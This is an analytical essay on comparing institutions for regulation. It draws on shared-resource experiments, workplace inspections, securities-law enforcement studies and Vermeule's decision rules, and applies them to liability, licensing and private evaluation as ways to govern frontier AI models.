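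### Shared resources in the laboratory

Political theorists often assume that people cannot commit themselves to restraint unless an outside authority enforces it. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this assumption with a game about a shared resource, such as a fishery.

Eight players each received a stock of tokens in every round. They divided the tokens between the resource and a safe investment that paid 5 cents a token. If the group put X tokens into the resource, it returned, in cents,

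23X − 0.25X²,

which the players shared in proportion to the tokens each had put in. The group earned most when X was 36. But a player who cared only about her own earnings, and expected the others to do the same, would put in 8 tokens, which made a total of 64. When players had 10 tokens each, restraint would earn everyone 91 cents a round and selfishness 66 cents.

The experimenters then varied the rules. In some sessions players could discuss a plan face to face before choosing in private. In others they could pay a fee to fine another player, and in others they could do both. Ostrom (2005) gives results for a harder version, in which players had 25 tokens each and could do more damage. In the table, 100% means the group earned all the extra income the resource could provide, and 0% means it earned only what the safe investment would have paid.

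| Rules | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | −3% | −3% |
| Fines only | 39% | Gain wiped out |
| Repeated discussion | 62% | 62% |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Players agree on their own fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines on their own look moderately successful only if their costs are ignored. Players paid up to 20 cents to impose a fine, and the fined player lost up to 80 cents. A few players also took revenge by fining those they suspected of having punished them earlier.

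The top score is harder to interpret than the others because the groups chose whether to adopt their own fines. Four of the six groups given this choice did so, and the two that declined scored 56%. Groups that agree easily on fines might have cooperated well without them, which is the same selection problem as with the smoky towns.

Juan-Camilo Cardenas and two colleagues ran a similar game in ten Colombian villages whose people depended on local resources. In five villages, the players could talk to each other. In the other five, the experimenters announced a limit on the time each person could spend in the forest and gave each player a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected per round. Ostrom reports that players under this rule took more from the forest than those who could talk. The experiment compared discussion with weak regulation, which is a realistic choice where inspectors are scarce,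 but a 1 in 2 chance of inspection might have reversed the result.

### Letting people choose their rules

*The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) studied which rules people prefer after trying them. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and repeats it exactly.

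In the original experiment, 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. At the start of each round, everyone joined one of two communities, only one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Each person then decided how many of 20 tokens to give to a common project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the community's members. In a community of 12, someone who gave a token got back only about 0.13 of a token, although the community gained 0.6. Each token a member spent on punishment cost the target three.

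In the first round, 37% of participants chose the community with sanctions, but 93% chose it in the last. By then its members were giving an average of 19.3 tokens out of 20, compared with 3.2 in the other community. Sanctions probably didn't just attract people who were already generous, because more than half of the participants must have started in the community without sanctions, where the average contribution was 7 tokens, and finished in the one with them.

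A researcher who stopped measuring after four rounds would have concluded that sanctions made people poorer. In the early rounds, people in the community with sanctions earned about 37 tokens a round and the others about 43, because punishment was costly and had not yet changed anyone's habits. After the fifth round, the figures were about 47 and 41.

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five cities, the results met all three of their criteria: most people chose sanctions, and those who did contributed more and earned more. In Oxford only 64% chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in final earnings was too small to rule out chance. The researchers warn against applying the finding to other cultures. They also kept the original price of punishment, so they did not test how expensive it could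 become before people abandoned it.

Fines without discussion worked here but achieved nothing in Ostrom's fishery game. One difference is that every token given to the common project did the same amount of good, whereas each extra token in the fishery did more damage than the last. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) tested punishment in a shared-resource game in which costs and benefits were not proportional. Punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not players could also talk, and discussion worked significantly better. There is therefore no general answer to whether sanctions work, even in a laboratory, where researchers control nearly everything.

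### Random safety inspections in California

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied real employers rather than laboratory players risking a few dollars. California's workplace safety regulator had randomly chosen some of the workplaces it inspected. The study compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen.

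In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on the firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. This is strong evidence because workplaces were randomly selected for inspection and the researchers checked for harm to business as well as benefits to workers. However, a sample of this size could miss a small effect on jobs, so the study does not prove that inspections cost employers nothing.

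The study measured the effect of one more inspection in a state that already had safety rules, inspectors and compulsory insurance for injured workers. The uninspected employers were subject to the same system and knew that an inspector might come next year. If that knowledge made them more careful, the 9% figure understates the effect of the whole inspectorate. The study also did not test whether California would do better to abolish the inspectorate and let workers sue. Testing that would require assigning whole districts at random to inspectors or to courts, and few legislatures would agree. Field experiments therefore mostly measure changes within an institution. The evidence for choosing between institutions usually comes from comparing countries or periods, where the institutions were not assigned at random.

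### Securities laws in 49 countries

People who sell new shares know more about the company than the buyers do, and may hide bad news. A government can leave investors to rely on reputation and ordinary contract law. It can use what economists call private enforcement, requiring companies to disclose certain facts and making it easier for investors to sue. Or it can use public enforcement, giving a public agency power to investigate and punish.

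La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, use a Dutch case to show why the details of securities law matter. In 1987 and 1988 the bank ABN Amro sold bonds guaranteed by a German company, Co-op AG. The accounts in the prospectus left out 214 affiliated companies with debts of 1.5 billion marks, an omission that accounting law allowed. The bonds collapsed and investors sued the bank. After long litigation, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a bank in this position must investigate the company for itself. A clear rule from the start would have spared both sides much of the expense of the lawsuit.

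To compare such rules, La Porta and colleagues asked one lawyer in each of 49 countries to describe the law as it stood in December 2000, and turned the answers into scores between 0 and 1. The disclosure score averages six items, such as whether a prospectus must reveal each director's pay. The liability score measures how much an investor has to prove:

- 1 if she need only show that the prospectus was misleading;
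- two-thirds if she must also show that she relied on it or that it caused her loss;
- one-third if she must show negligence;
- 0 if she must show intent or gross negligence, or cannot recover her money at all.

The score for public enforcement reflected the regulator's formal position and powers. An October 2002 draft by La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer lists questions such as whether the appointing authority could dismiss the regulator at will, and whether the regulator could write rules, investigate and impose penalties.

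The researchers then compared these scores with the state of each country's stock market, including its size relative to the economy and the number of listed companies per head. They allowed for differences in wealth, the efficiency of the courts and the quality of company law, according to a summary of the study from the NBER, an American economic research organisation. Markets were more developed where the law required more disclosure and made it easier to sue. La Porta and colleagues found little evidence that public enforcement helped.

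Howell Jackson and Mark Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, measured public enforcement by regulators' budgets and staff, and reached a different result from work that measured it by regulators' legal powers. They found that countries with better-resourced regulators had more developed markets, and that public enforcement mattered about as much as disclosure and more than liability rules.

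An invented example with four countries shows how a change of measure can do this.

| Country | Regulator's formal powers | Staff per million people | Stock market as share of economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 20% |
| B | 0.9 | 20 | 100% |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| D | 0.5 | 20 | 100% |

Average market size is 60% both in the two countries with strong formal powers and in the two with weak powers, so enforcement appears to make no difference when it is measured by powers. It appears to make a large difference when measured by staff, because the well-staffed countries average 100% and the others 20%. The results differ because a regulator with two investigators cannot use most of its formal powers.

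Measuring regulators by their staff and budgets makes it hard to tell cause from effect. A large stock market needs more supervision and can pay for it through fees, so the size of the market may explain the regulator's budget rather than result from it. The comparison with private liability also became less even. La Porta and colleagues compared laws on paper for both public and private enforcement, whereas Jackson and Roe compared money and staff on the public side with laws on paper on the private side. The private counterpart of a regulator's budget would be the number of lawsuits investors bring, or what they spend on them.

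The original finding was also less stable than the published article suggests. The 2002 draft reported that public enforcement benefited markets, especially in countries with efficient bureaucracies, but the July 2003 version found "almost no evidence" of this. The lawyers had not all confirmed their answers when the first draft appeared, so corrected data may explain the change. Still, a conclusion that reverses within nine months is a weak basis for deciding whether a country needs a regulator. The benefit of disclosure rules is better supported, because both teams found it with different measures of enforcement. However, disclosure rules were stricter and suing was easier in countries whose legal systems descend from English common law, and those countries may differ in other ways that help stock markets.

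### Poland and the Czech Republic

A researcher who studies two countries instead of 49 can follow events in more detail. In *Coase Versus the Coasians*, Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer (2001) compared Poland and the Czech Republic, two neighbours that had to build stock markets in the 1990s after communism. Their courts had little experience of financial disputes, and neither country could wait decades for judges to acquire it.

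From 1991, Poland had a securities commission with strong reasons to enforce a strict law. The Czech government preferred a lighter approach and left supervision to its finance ministry until 1998. The Polish market grew quickly, while the Czech one stagnated and insiders stripped assets from many companies. Glaeser and his colleagues concluded that a motivated regulator can do better than courts when judges have little incentive to investigate complicated cases.

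Comparing the two countries holds several things roughly constant, including the communist past and the date of the reforms. It also shows a mechanism, which the 49-country study does not, because a historian can see what the regulator did and what companies did next. But the countries differed in more than their regulation. The Czech government gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares, which put well over a thousand companies on the market within a few years, many of them poor prospects for outside investors, while the Warsaw exchange opened with only five companies. Some of the Czech decline would probably have happened under any regulator, and two cases are not enough to calculate how much.

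Shleifer co-wrote both this study and the one that found little benefit from public enforcement. The two findings are compatible if the benefit depends on whether regulators use their powers, which can be seen in a historical study but not in an index of legal powers. Jackson and Roe's result also fits this explanation.

### Studying institutions at close range

The securities studies illustrate Shaffer's claim that comparative institutional analysis is empty without empirical study. Two analysts can both apply the method correctly and reach opposite answers if they make different assumptions about how many investigators a regulator has.

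Shaffer describes how fieldwork changed his assumptions. He went to Geneva to study the World Trade Organization (WTO), expecting to find that it favoured trade over the environment. Representatives of developing countries told him that his questions reflected the outlook of rich countries. He checked this against the minutes of WTO meetings, tabulating who had spoken and on what. Campaigners mostly sided with their own region's governments, whereas he had expected environmentalists to be on one side and business on the other.

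He then visited Thailand to study an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require trawlers to use nets that sea turtles could escape. People near the nesting beaches earned less than a dollar a day and had reason to steal turtle eggs. Hotels for Western tourists had destroyed nesting sites, and the ban had ruined some shrimp farmers overnight. An analyst in Washington listing the affected parties could easily have left out most of these people, and no later calculation would have corrected the omission.

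Shaffer hopes to use such work to build "conditional theory", which explains when an institution performs well instead of ranking institutions once and for all. The laboratory results support this aim, since fines worked in one game and failed in another. Vermeule thinks questions about institutions are empirical in principle but "intractable in practice", partly because findings from the cases studied may not hold for others. His objection applies to fieldwork as well as statistics, since interviews in Thailand can show that an assumption is wrong but not how often it is wrong elsewhere. Still, a method that catches large errors is useful even if it cannot produce precise estimates, because large errors are the most likely to change a ranking.

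### What carries over to advanced AI

The Californian study could detect a 9% fall in injuries because it had 818 workplaces and injuries were common. There are perhaps ten frontier developers, so a researcher who assigned five to each of two arrangements would find only very large effects. The developers also watch and copy each other, so a rule for five of them would soon affect the others.

Catastrophes are harder still to study because none has happened. Suppose a developer's yearly chance of causing one is 0.2% under one arrangement and 0.1% under another. Ten developers would together have about a 90% chance of going five years without a catastrophe under the first arrangement and 95% under the second, so that outcome is almost equally likely under both even though the first is twice as dangerous.

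Finance has already produced a false reassurance of this kind. *Varieties of New Legal Realism* (Nourse and Shaffer 2009) points out that Posner's 2007 textbook praised economists' new methods of pricing financial products because they "have worked". Two years later, after the financial crisis, Posner published *A Failure of Capitalism*.

Findings about how people behave under rules have a better chance of applying to developers. Schmitt, Swope and Walker changed Ostrom's fishery game so that only six of the eight players could talk to each other. Ostrom reports the results of two versions, one in which the two outsiders could invest as much as they liked and one in which the experimenters limited them to between 4 and 12 tokens.

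| | Rounds with an agreement | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| All eight players can talk | 95% | 73% |
| Two outsiders, no limit | 31% | 6% |
| Two outsiders, with a limit | 98% | 80% |

Without a limit, the six blamed the outsiders whenever use of the resource was too high, and broke their own agreements half the time. If developers behave similarly, a safety pact that most of them join could collapse because of the few that stay out, and a modest legal limit on those few could save it. But the figures come from a handful of sessions, and the players, like the villagers of Törbel, were protecting their own income, not strangers.

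Given the dispute over securities laws, someone comparing AI regulators should count the staff who can understand a developer's safety tests, and find out how often those staff ask to see the tests, before giving an agency credit for its legal powers.

Researchers can also run experiments on parts of an arrangement. Ten developers may release dozens of models and run thousands of tests, so a government could assign evaluators to models at random and have a second team repeat some of their work, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings. It could also plant known flaws in test models. If evaluators chosen by the developer found 30 of 50 flaws and evaluators assigned by the government found 45, the government could see the difference within weeks, without waiting for a disaster. It would have to repeat the test as models changed, and the test would cover only flaws it already knew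 how to plant.

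## Choosing when performance cannot be estimated

Tests with planted flaws can compare evaluators, but they can't show whether a licensing agency will still resist pressure from developers in ten years. A legislature may have to choose an arrangement before anyone can estimate how well it would work.

Vermeule's *Judging Under Uncertainty* (2006) builds a theory of legal interpretation around the difficulty of estimating how institutions perform. He thinks nobody can establish the relevant facts about judges, legislatures and agencies with reasonable effort in the time available, so judges need a rule for deciding without those facts.

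### Vermeule's rule for judges

One of Vermeule's main examples is legislative history, the committee reports and debates that come before a law. American lawyers have long argued about whether judges may use it. Vermeule asks whether judges who use it reach better decisions, and *Judicial Interpretation in the Cost-Benefit Crucible* (Siegel, 2007) explains why Vermeule doubts that anyone can find out. Legislative history may reveal what Congress meant, but a judge can also misread it, as Vermeule believes the Supreme Court did in a famous 1892 case. To measure the overall effect, researchers would first have to agree on which decisions were correct.

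Vermeule therefore applies the principle of insufficient reason. Since nobody knows whether legislative history does more good than harm, judges should assume that its good and bad effects cancel out. Judges do know that it takes up a lot of their time and lawyers' time, so they should ignore it. When a statute's text is clear, they should apply it, and when it isn't, they should accept the interpretation of the agency that administers the law. Vermeule extends this reasoning to the Constitution and would have courts leave its open-ended provisions, including those on free speech and equal protection, to legislatures.

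Siegel replies that the effects cancel out only if judges know nothing at all about them. Suppose a right decision is worth $100,000 more than a wrong one, and studying the legislative history costs $10,000 a case. If it corrects the decision in a share h of cases and spoils it in the rest, the average gain before costs is

(2h − 1) × $100,000.

The gain is zero when h is 50%. If h is 60%, the figure Siegel uses, the gain is $20,000, twice the cost. Siegel gives a reason to expect better than even odds when judges depart from a text that seems absurd. The judges see how the text applies to an actual case, whereas legislators had to imagine every case in advance.

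He also thinks Vermeule is selective about which costs to ignore. The Communications Act appeared to require the Federal Communications Commission to hold a hearing before its final refusal of a broadcasting licence, but in 1956 the Supreme Court let the commission skip the hearing when an application plainly broke its valid rules. A literal reading might have saved judges some work, but it would have forced the commission to hold pointless hearings, perhaps hundreds a year. If Vermeule may assume that unknown costs cancel out, his critics may assume that the savings he expects from literal readings cancel out too.

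### What context can add

Shaffer objects that Vermeule makes a single choice for every case, whatever the context. There is some evidence about context. William Eskridge, a law professor, found that Congress was more likely to override decisions that relied on a law's "plain meaning", which suggests that such decisions more often contradict what Congress wanted. Vermeule ranked this research "among the best available" but would not generalise from it. Nourse and Shaffer point out that he offers no empirical research of his own.

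Vermeule's caution is reasonable, since Congress responds only to decisions it notices. But if Eskridge's evidence makes one answer more likely than the other, the effects no longer cancel out, even if the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Eskridge also accused Vermeule of "agency nirvana". Vermeule examines judges' mistakes in detail, but trusts agencies because they are experts and each can settle on one interpretation of the statute it administers. This is the nirvana fallacy if he does not examine agencies' mistakes as closely. Vermeule's conclusion may still be right. Eskridge's *Expanding Chevron's Domain* (2013) used Komesar's method to compare courts with agencies and, like Vermeule, gave agencies the main role in interpreting statutes. The Supreme Court moved in the opposite direction in 2024, when its *Loper Bright* decision ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations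 of law.

The contextual approach suits judges because they have thousands of past cases to study. A legislature considering a new kind of agency has much less evidence. Vermeule's version of the principle of insufficient reason, which treats unknown effects as cancelling out, would serve the legislature badly because the cost of running a new agency is usually easier to estimate than the benefit. A legislature that always applied the principle would count the cost but not the benefit, so it would never create a new agency. Other decision rules take into account how large the benefit might be.

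### Four decision rules

Suppose a legislature must choose among liability alone, licensing by a public agency, and compulsory checks by private evaluators to govern frontier models for the next ten years. The risk from the models may be low or high. If it is high, the regulator may be competent or captured by developers. The invented losses below, in billions of dollars, include harm, running costs and the benefits lost when models are unavailable.

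| | Low risk | High risk, able regulator | High risk, captured regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Licensing | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| Private evaluators | 5 | 32 | 36 |

Liability imposes little burden if the models are safe, but does little to prevent a catastrophe. Licensing delays useful models, and its success depends heavily on the regulator. Private evaluators are less effective than an able regulator, but their performance weakens less if developers capture the agency that supervises the evaluators.

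The legislature could use any of four rules:

- **Expected loss.** Multiply each loss by the probability of the state in which it occurs, add up the results for each arrangement, and choose the lowest total.
- **Equal weighting.** Do the same, but treat every state as equally likely.
- **Least-worst outcome.** Find the largest loss each arrangement could produce, and choose the arrangement for which it is smallest.
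- **Least regret.** Regret is the difference between an arrangement's loss and the smallest loss available in the same state. Find each arrangement's largest regret, and choose the arrangement for which it is smallest.

Licensing, for example, has a regret of 9 if the risk is low, because it loses 10 when liability would have lost 1. Its regret is 0 with an able regulator and 9 with a captured one, so its largest regret is 9. The last column below shows expected losses for a legislature that assigns a 95% chance to low risk and 2.5% to each of the other two states.

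| | Average loss, equal weights | Worst loss | Largest regret | Expected loss, 95% low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 33.7 | 50 | 40 | **3.5** |
| Licensing | **21.7** | 45 | **9** | 10.9 |
| Private evaluators | 24.3 | **36** | 22 | 6.5 |

Equal weighting and least regret favour licensing, the least-worst rule favours private evaluators, and a strong belief in low risk favours liability. People who agree on every figure in the first table could therefore defend any of the three arrangements.

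The legislature doesn't need an exact probability to choose by expected loss. If the two high-risk states are equally likely, licensing is best when the chance of low risk is below about 57%, private evaluators are best between 57% and 80%, and liability is best above 80%. Two legislators who put the chance at 60% and 75% should therefore both vote for private evaluators.

*The case for AI liability* (Weil 2025) argues that deep disagreement about AI risk favours liability, because licensing requires society to agree beforehand on how much risk to accept, whereas liability adjusts to the harm that occurs. This is an advantage for harms that developers can pay for. But a legislature that relies on liability alone is still betting on the size of the risk, and if it is wrong it will suffer the loss in the second or third column. In this example, liability would beat licensing under equal weighting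 only if its high-risk losses were below $32 billion rather than $50 billion.

### Where the rules go wrong

The result of equal weighting depends on how an analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose she splits "low risk" into three states, in which models cause no accidents, a few small ones or many small ones, and gives each the losses she had assigned to low risk. Low risk now has three-fifths of the weight instead of one-third. The average loss is 16.6 for private evaluators and 17 for licensing, so the recommendation changes even though she has learned nothing new.

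The least-worst rule ignores how likely the worst outcome is. If the risk were certain to be high and developers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of capturing the regulator, the rule would still choose private evaluators. Private evaluators would save $9 billion if capture happened, but cost an extra $22 billion in the far more likely case that it didn't.

Precautions can also make the feared outcome more likely. *A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of a later book by Vermeule on constitutions, describes his warning that rules meant to prevent unlikely political dangers may cause them. For example, if developers have captured a licensing agency, its approval could persuade people to trust a dangerous model.

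The least-regret choice depends on which options are compared. Suppose the analyst adds a ban on new frontier models. The ban would lose $60 billion if the risk is low, because everyone would go without useful models, and $20 billion if the risk is high, because fewer models would have been worth releasing. Adding it raises licensing's regret with a captured regulator from $9 billion to $25 billion, so private evaluators, with a largest regret of $22 billion, become the best choice. The ban has a regret of $59 billion and is the worst choice under this rule, yet adding it changes which of the other arrangements ranks first. The rule's result is therefore only as reliable as the analyst's judgement about whether a ban is feasible.

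Vermeule also uses satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough. It saves time, but whoever sets the standard largely decides the outcome. If "good enough" means no loss above $40 billion, only private evaluators qualify. If it means an average loss below $25 billion under equal weighting, licensing also qualifies.

Vermeule (2015), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, argues that an agency with no good reason to prefer any option may reasonably flip a coin, and that courts should accept the result. That seems right for a choice between reviewing a law every four years or every five. It is less convincing for the choice between licensing and liability, because the possible losses differ so much that even rough probabilities are useful. The ranges of 57% and 80% are more useful here than any rule that discards rough probabilities, provided that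 people test the ranges with different estimates of the losses.

### Harm that cannot be undone

A legislature that could learn the true state before choosing would pick liability if the risk was low, licensing if the risk was high and the regulator was capable, and private evaluators if the regulator was captured. With equal weights, its average loss would be $15.7 billion instead of the $21.7 billion it expects from licensing. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $6 billion for the information.

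The legislature might instead choose now and switch later. Suppose a tenth of each loss falls in the first year, after which everyone learns which state they are in. If the legislature starts with liability and can switch freely, its average loss is $17.5 billion. That is less than the $21.7 billion it would lose on average by adopting licensing permanently, although licensing is better than liability when the choice is permanent.

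This advantage disappears if serious harm may come early. Suppose that, when the risk is high, half of liability's $50 billion loss falls in the first year. Starting with liability then produces an average loss of $28.3 billion even if the legislature can switch, so permanent licensing is better. Repealing a bad licensing law would still allow the delayed models to be released, whereas deaths from a catastrophe are irreversible.

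The example also assumes that a year is enough to learn the truth. A few years without a catastrophe reveal little about the risk, so being able to revise a law helps little unless evidence arrives before a disaster. Tests of evaluators and reports of minor incidents can provide some of that evidence.

Laws can be hard to reverse too. A licensed developer may defend a licensing scheme because it keeps out competitors, and the agency's staff may defend it to protect their jobs. Vermeule (2002), in *Judicial Review and Institutional Choice*, observes that a court ruling may create new interest groups that protect it from reversal. He mentions this as one account of what followed *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, which the Supreme Court did not overrule until 2022.

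Legislatures can make a law expire unless they renew it. But this favours the law's opponents, who then only have to block the renewal. If a licensing law lapsed while the risk was high and the regulator was capable, and liability replaced it, the loss over ten years would rise from $10 billion to $50 billion. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force unless the legislature votes to change it favours the law's supporters instead. The choice should depend on whether it would be harder to correct losing a good law or keeping a bad one.

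### Institutions that depend on each other

The loss table treats each arrangement as a separate choice, but institutions affect one another's performance. The joint use of liability and regulation, discussed earlier, is one example of this institutional complementarity. In Masahiko Aoki's model, groups in two areas of life each choose a rule, and the benefit of one group's choice depends on the other's, so two quite different combinations of rules can each be stable.

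Suppose a regulator can inspect developers in confidence or make them publish their safety records, and courts can restrict lawsuits against developers or allow them widely. Both the regulator and the courts want to maximize the yearly gain to society. The figures below show that gain for each combination, in invented units.

| | Courts restrict lawsuits | Courts allow lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspections | 6 | 3 |
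| Published safety records | 2 | 10 |

Confidential inspections work fairly well when lawsuits are rare, because developers can speak frankly to inspectors. Published records are useful when victims can sue, because they provide evidence. If the country starts with confidential inspections and few lawsuits, it gains 6. The gain would fall to 2 if only the regulator changed and started publishing records, and to 3 if only the courts changed and started allowing lawsuits. Neither the regulator nor the courts have a reason to change alone, although changing together would raise the gain to 10.

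An analyst who evaluates one reform at a time would reject both. She should compare whole combinations, including what would happen between the two changes, which could matter a great deal. Vermeule compares such situations to that of subsistence farmers who can't switch to more productive methods because they would starve before the first harvest. Under Williamson's remediableness test, the country should stay where it is if the drawbacks of the transition would outweigh the benefit of the extra 4 units a year.

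Institutions can also weaken each other. Vermeule discusses the legal scholar James Thayer's concern that legislators may take less care to respect the constitution if they expect courts to catch their mistakes. If courts then miss some of those mistakes, there could be more unconstitutional laws than there would be without judicial review. Similarly, if developers rely on a licensing agency to find dangerous flaws, they may search less carefully themselves. An estimate of how many flaws the agency catches would then overstate how much harm it prevents.

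### Repeated lawmaking

Choosing an institution rarely settles a matter. Terence Halliday and Bruce Carruthers studied how countries reformed their corporate insolvency laws and found that lawmaking tends to go in cycles. Shaffer summarises four causes:

- People disagree about the problem that the law is supposed to solve.
- The people who put the law into practice are not the people who wrote it.
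- The law contains contradictions.
- Its wording leaves important questions open.

Under California's 2026 law on independent verification organisations, a state agency must still decide what qualifies an organisation for designation. Developers that lost an argument in the legislature can raise it again with the agency, where fewer members of the public will notice. If the agency weakens the scheme, the scheme's supporters may return to the legislature for a new law.

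A comparison that stops when the legislature votes will therefore miss much of what happens. Analysts can ask who will write the detailed rules, who was absent from the first round and what they could do in the second. Analysts can't predict every round, but they can avoid assuming that a bill will work as written. Shaffer adds that an institution's habits of thought can become entrenched, so putting different people in charge may not change its decisions quickly.

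### Who makes the choice

The legislature that chooses between institutions is itself an institution, with the biases Komesar describes. Developers that might capture a licensing agency can also lobby over whether to create one. Courts are no more neutral when they decide how much power courts should have, and Vermeule's example is a 1980 Supreme Court case about judges' pay. An analyst could compare ways of choosing who decides, but someone would have to act on that comparison too, and the same problem would arise again at each further step.

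In practice, people start with the institutions that already hold power, and an analyst can use their actions as evidence. Suppose the risk is known to be high and k is the chance that developers capture the regulator. From the loss table, the expected loss is then 10 + 35k for licensing and 32 + 4k for private evaluators, so licensing is better if k is below about 71%. If developers wrote the licensing bill and their opponents had no hearing, that is a reason to raise k. It is weak evidence by itself, because a company may support a good law to restrain its rivals.

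The design of a bill can lower k, but protection from political dismissal has become less dependable since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on independent agencies. A legislature could instead split the powers to choose evaluators, pay them and review their work among different bodies. Each additional body makes capture harder but also makes decisions easier to block.

Vermeule thinks that analysis eventually can no longer guide people who are considering large constitutional changes, and that they take a "leap of faith" when the existing system's faults become conspicuous and seem intolerable. He is predicting what people do, not recommending it. The prediction is worrying for risks that give little warning, because a legislature may not consider changing an arrangement until the catastrophe has happened.

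### AI inside courts and agencies

An institution's past performance is a poorer guide to its future performance when it adopts new technology. According to Caputo, American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 they classed as high-impact. At the same time, the government was cutting its expert staff. A study of how an agency performed five years ago may therefore describe an organisation whose abilities and costs have since changed.

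Caputo argues that agencies have long faced a "capability-accountability trap". They need expertise to regulate complicated technology, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislatures and the public to check. Lawmakers and judges responded by requiring agencies to give reasons and keep detailed records, which has made government slow. Changing a single number in the American standard for fine-particle air pollution recently took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

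AI could help agencies read the comments and help courts find the assumptions on which a decision depends. If it makes both jobs easier, a country could have a more capable regulator without giving up as much oversight. But this benefit depends on the checks being independent. Suppose an agency's AI system misses a serious problem in 500 of 10,000 files. If a court's system misses 5% of problems, and its mistakes are unrelated to the agency's, it will miss only about 25 of those 500. If both use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, the court's system will miss all 500. An agency that relies on a frontier developer's model to assess that developer's safety tests has a further problem, since the company being assessed also supplies the tool for assessing it.

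AI also changes who can afford to take part. The resident who lost $20 to soot would not spend $50 learning about it and $5,000 on a lawyer. If an AI system could do both jobs for $5, suing would be worthwhile whenever she had more than a 25% chance of recovering the $20. Writing to the agency would still not be worthwhile, because she could free-ride on other people's letters. Cheap AI may therefore increase lawsuits more than political participation, though it would also make it easier for campaign groups to produce expert comments.

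Courts would need some way to handle the extra claims. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts for their own tasks as well, such as suing a supplier that fails to deliver data. He also discusses AI systems that write judicial opinions, and cites research for and against using them as judges. Some of the objections will no longer apply as models improve. But although AI judges would decide cases faster, their worst case would be larger, because an error in a widely used model could affect thousands of cases before anyone notices, while a human judge's mistaken habit affects only her own.

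Deciding how much to delegate to AI is also an institutional choice. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares it to Congress delegating power to agencies that know more than it does. He suggests giving AI systems limited tasks with clear aims, requiring them to give reasons, letting the public contribute, and reserving some decisions for people. For example, an AI system might work out the threshold at which a model needs a full safety evaluation, while an accountable official decides whether to adopt it. Caputo calls these ideas preliminary. The reasons an AI system gives, however, may not be the ones that produced its decision. Human officials can mislead courts in the same way, but Caputo hopes that research into how models work will eventually make AI easier to check than people.

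His later article proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests and changes. Courts would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its systems properly. An update that in effect changed the rule the agency was applying would require a new legal procedure. Without such a requirement, a legislature could choose a regulator after careful study and find a year later that a software update had changed how the regulator decides cases.

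## The method applied to advanced AI

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, made one of the first comparisons of institutions for governing AI. He examined legislatures, agencies and courts, and knew of no earlier work that had asked which was best equipped to govern it. He left out markets and voluntary bodies.

### Scherer's comparison

A legislature can decide how much risk the public should bear, because its members answer to voters. But they know little about the technology and have little time to learn. Scherer reports that after the 2012 elections, new members of the US Congress were advised to spend four or five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls. Party leaders expected them to spend about half as long on committee hearings, votes and meetings with constituents. He concludes that legislators should set the goals of AI policy and delegate the details.

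An agency can hire specialists, run its own investigations and act before anyone is hurt. Scherer doubts that these advantages are as large for AI as for older industries. When a technology is new, the few people who understand it can earn more from developers than from the government. Rules also take so long to write that a product may cause harm or become obsolete before they apply.

Courts are good at establishing what happened in a particular case and dividing responsibility among several companies. They are worse at judging a technology as a whole, because they see only the cases in which it did harm. Lawyers choose cases for the likely payout, so they may sue over the most visible AI systems rather than the most dangerous ones. Scherer also notes that money buys influence in all three institutions, but he declines to say which is most affected. This leaves a gap in his comparison, because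 the ranking can reverse if some institutions resist that influence better than others.

His proposed law would use each institution for what it does best. The legislature would set the goals and create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Developers of certified systems would be liable only for negligence. Uncertified systems would be subject to strict liability, and a victim could recover full damages from any company that helped make, sell or operate them. The agency would run its own tests but could not ban a system. Courts would decide whether the system that did the harm was the version the agency had certified. If the companies behind a certified system were insolvent, victims could claim from a public fund.

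A developer would seek a certificate if it cost less than the liability it removed. Suppose a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The developer in the earlier example could pay no more than its $100 billion in assets, so its expected cost under strict liability is $100 million a year. If certification would delay a model by a month and cost $500 million in lost sales, the developer would release the model uncertified, and the agency could not stop it. Scherer's scheme therefore suits moderate harms better than catastrophes.

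In an article for the IEET, a technology think tank, the legal philosopher John Danaher raised two other objections. A loose network of developers with no product to sell might ignore the scheme. And if AI systems do things their designers did not expect, officials cannot confidently certify them as safe. Scherer partly answers the second objection by letting the agency limit a certificate to particular uses, though a limit helps only if the system stays within it. Danaher thought the scheme would probably be better than nothing but would seem inadequate to people worried about human extinction.

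### What has changed since 2016

Training a frontier model now takes enormous data centres, which a regulator can find. Scherer feared that people could build AI discreetly, with little physical infrastructure, although he correctly expected governments and large companies to lead in the most powerful systems. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, and other states have copied its law, whereas Scherer thought that a single state could regulate only a small share of AI research.

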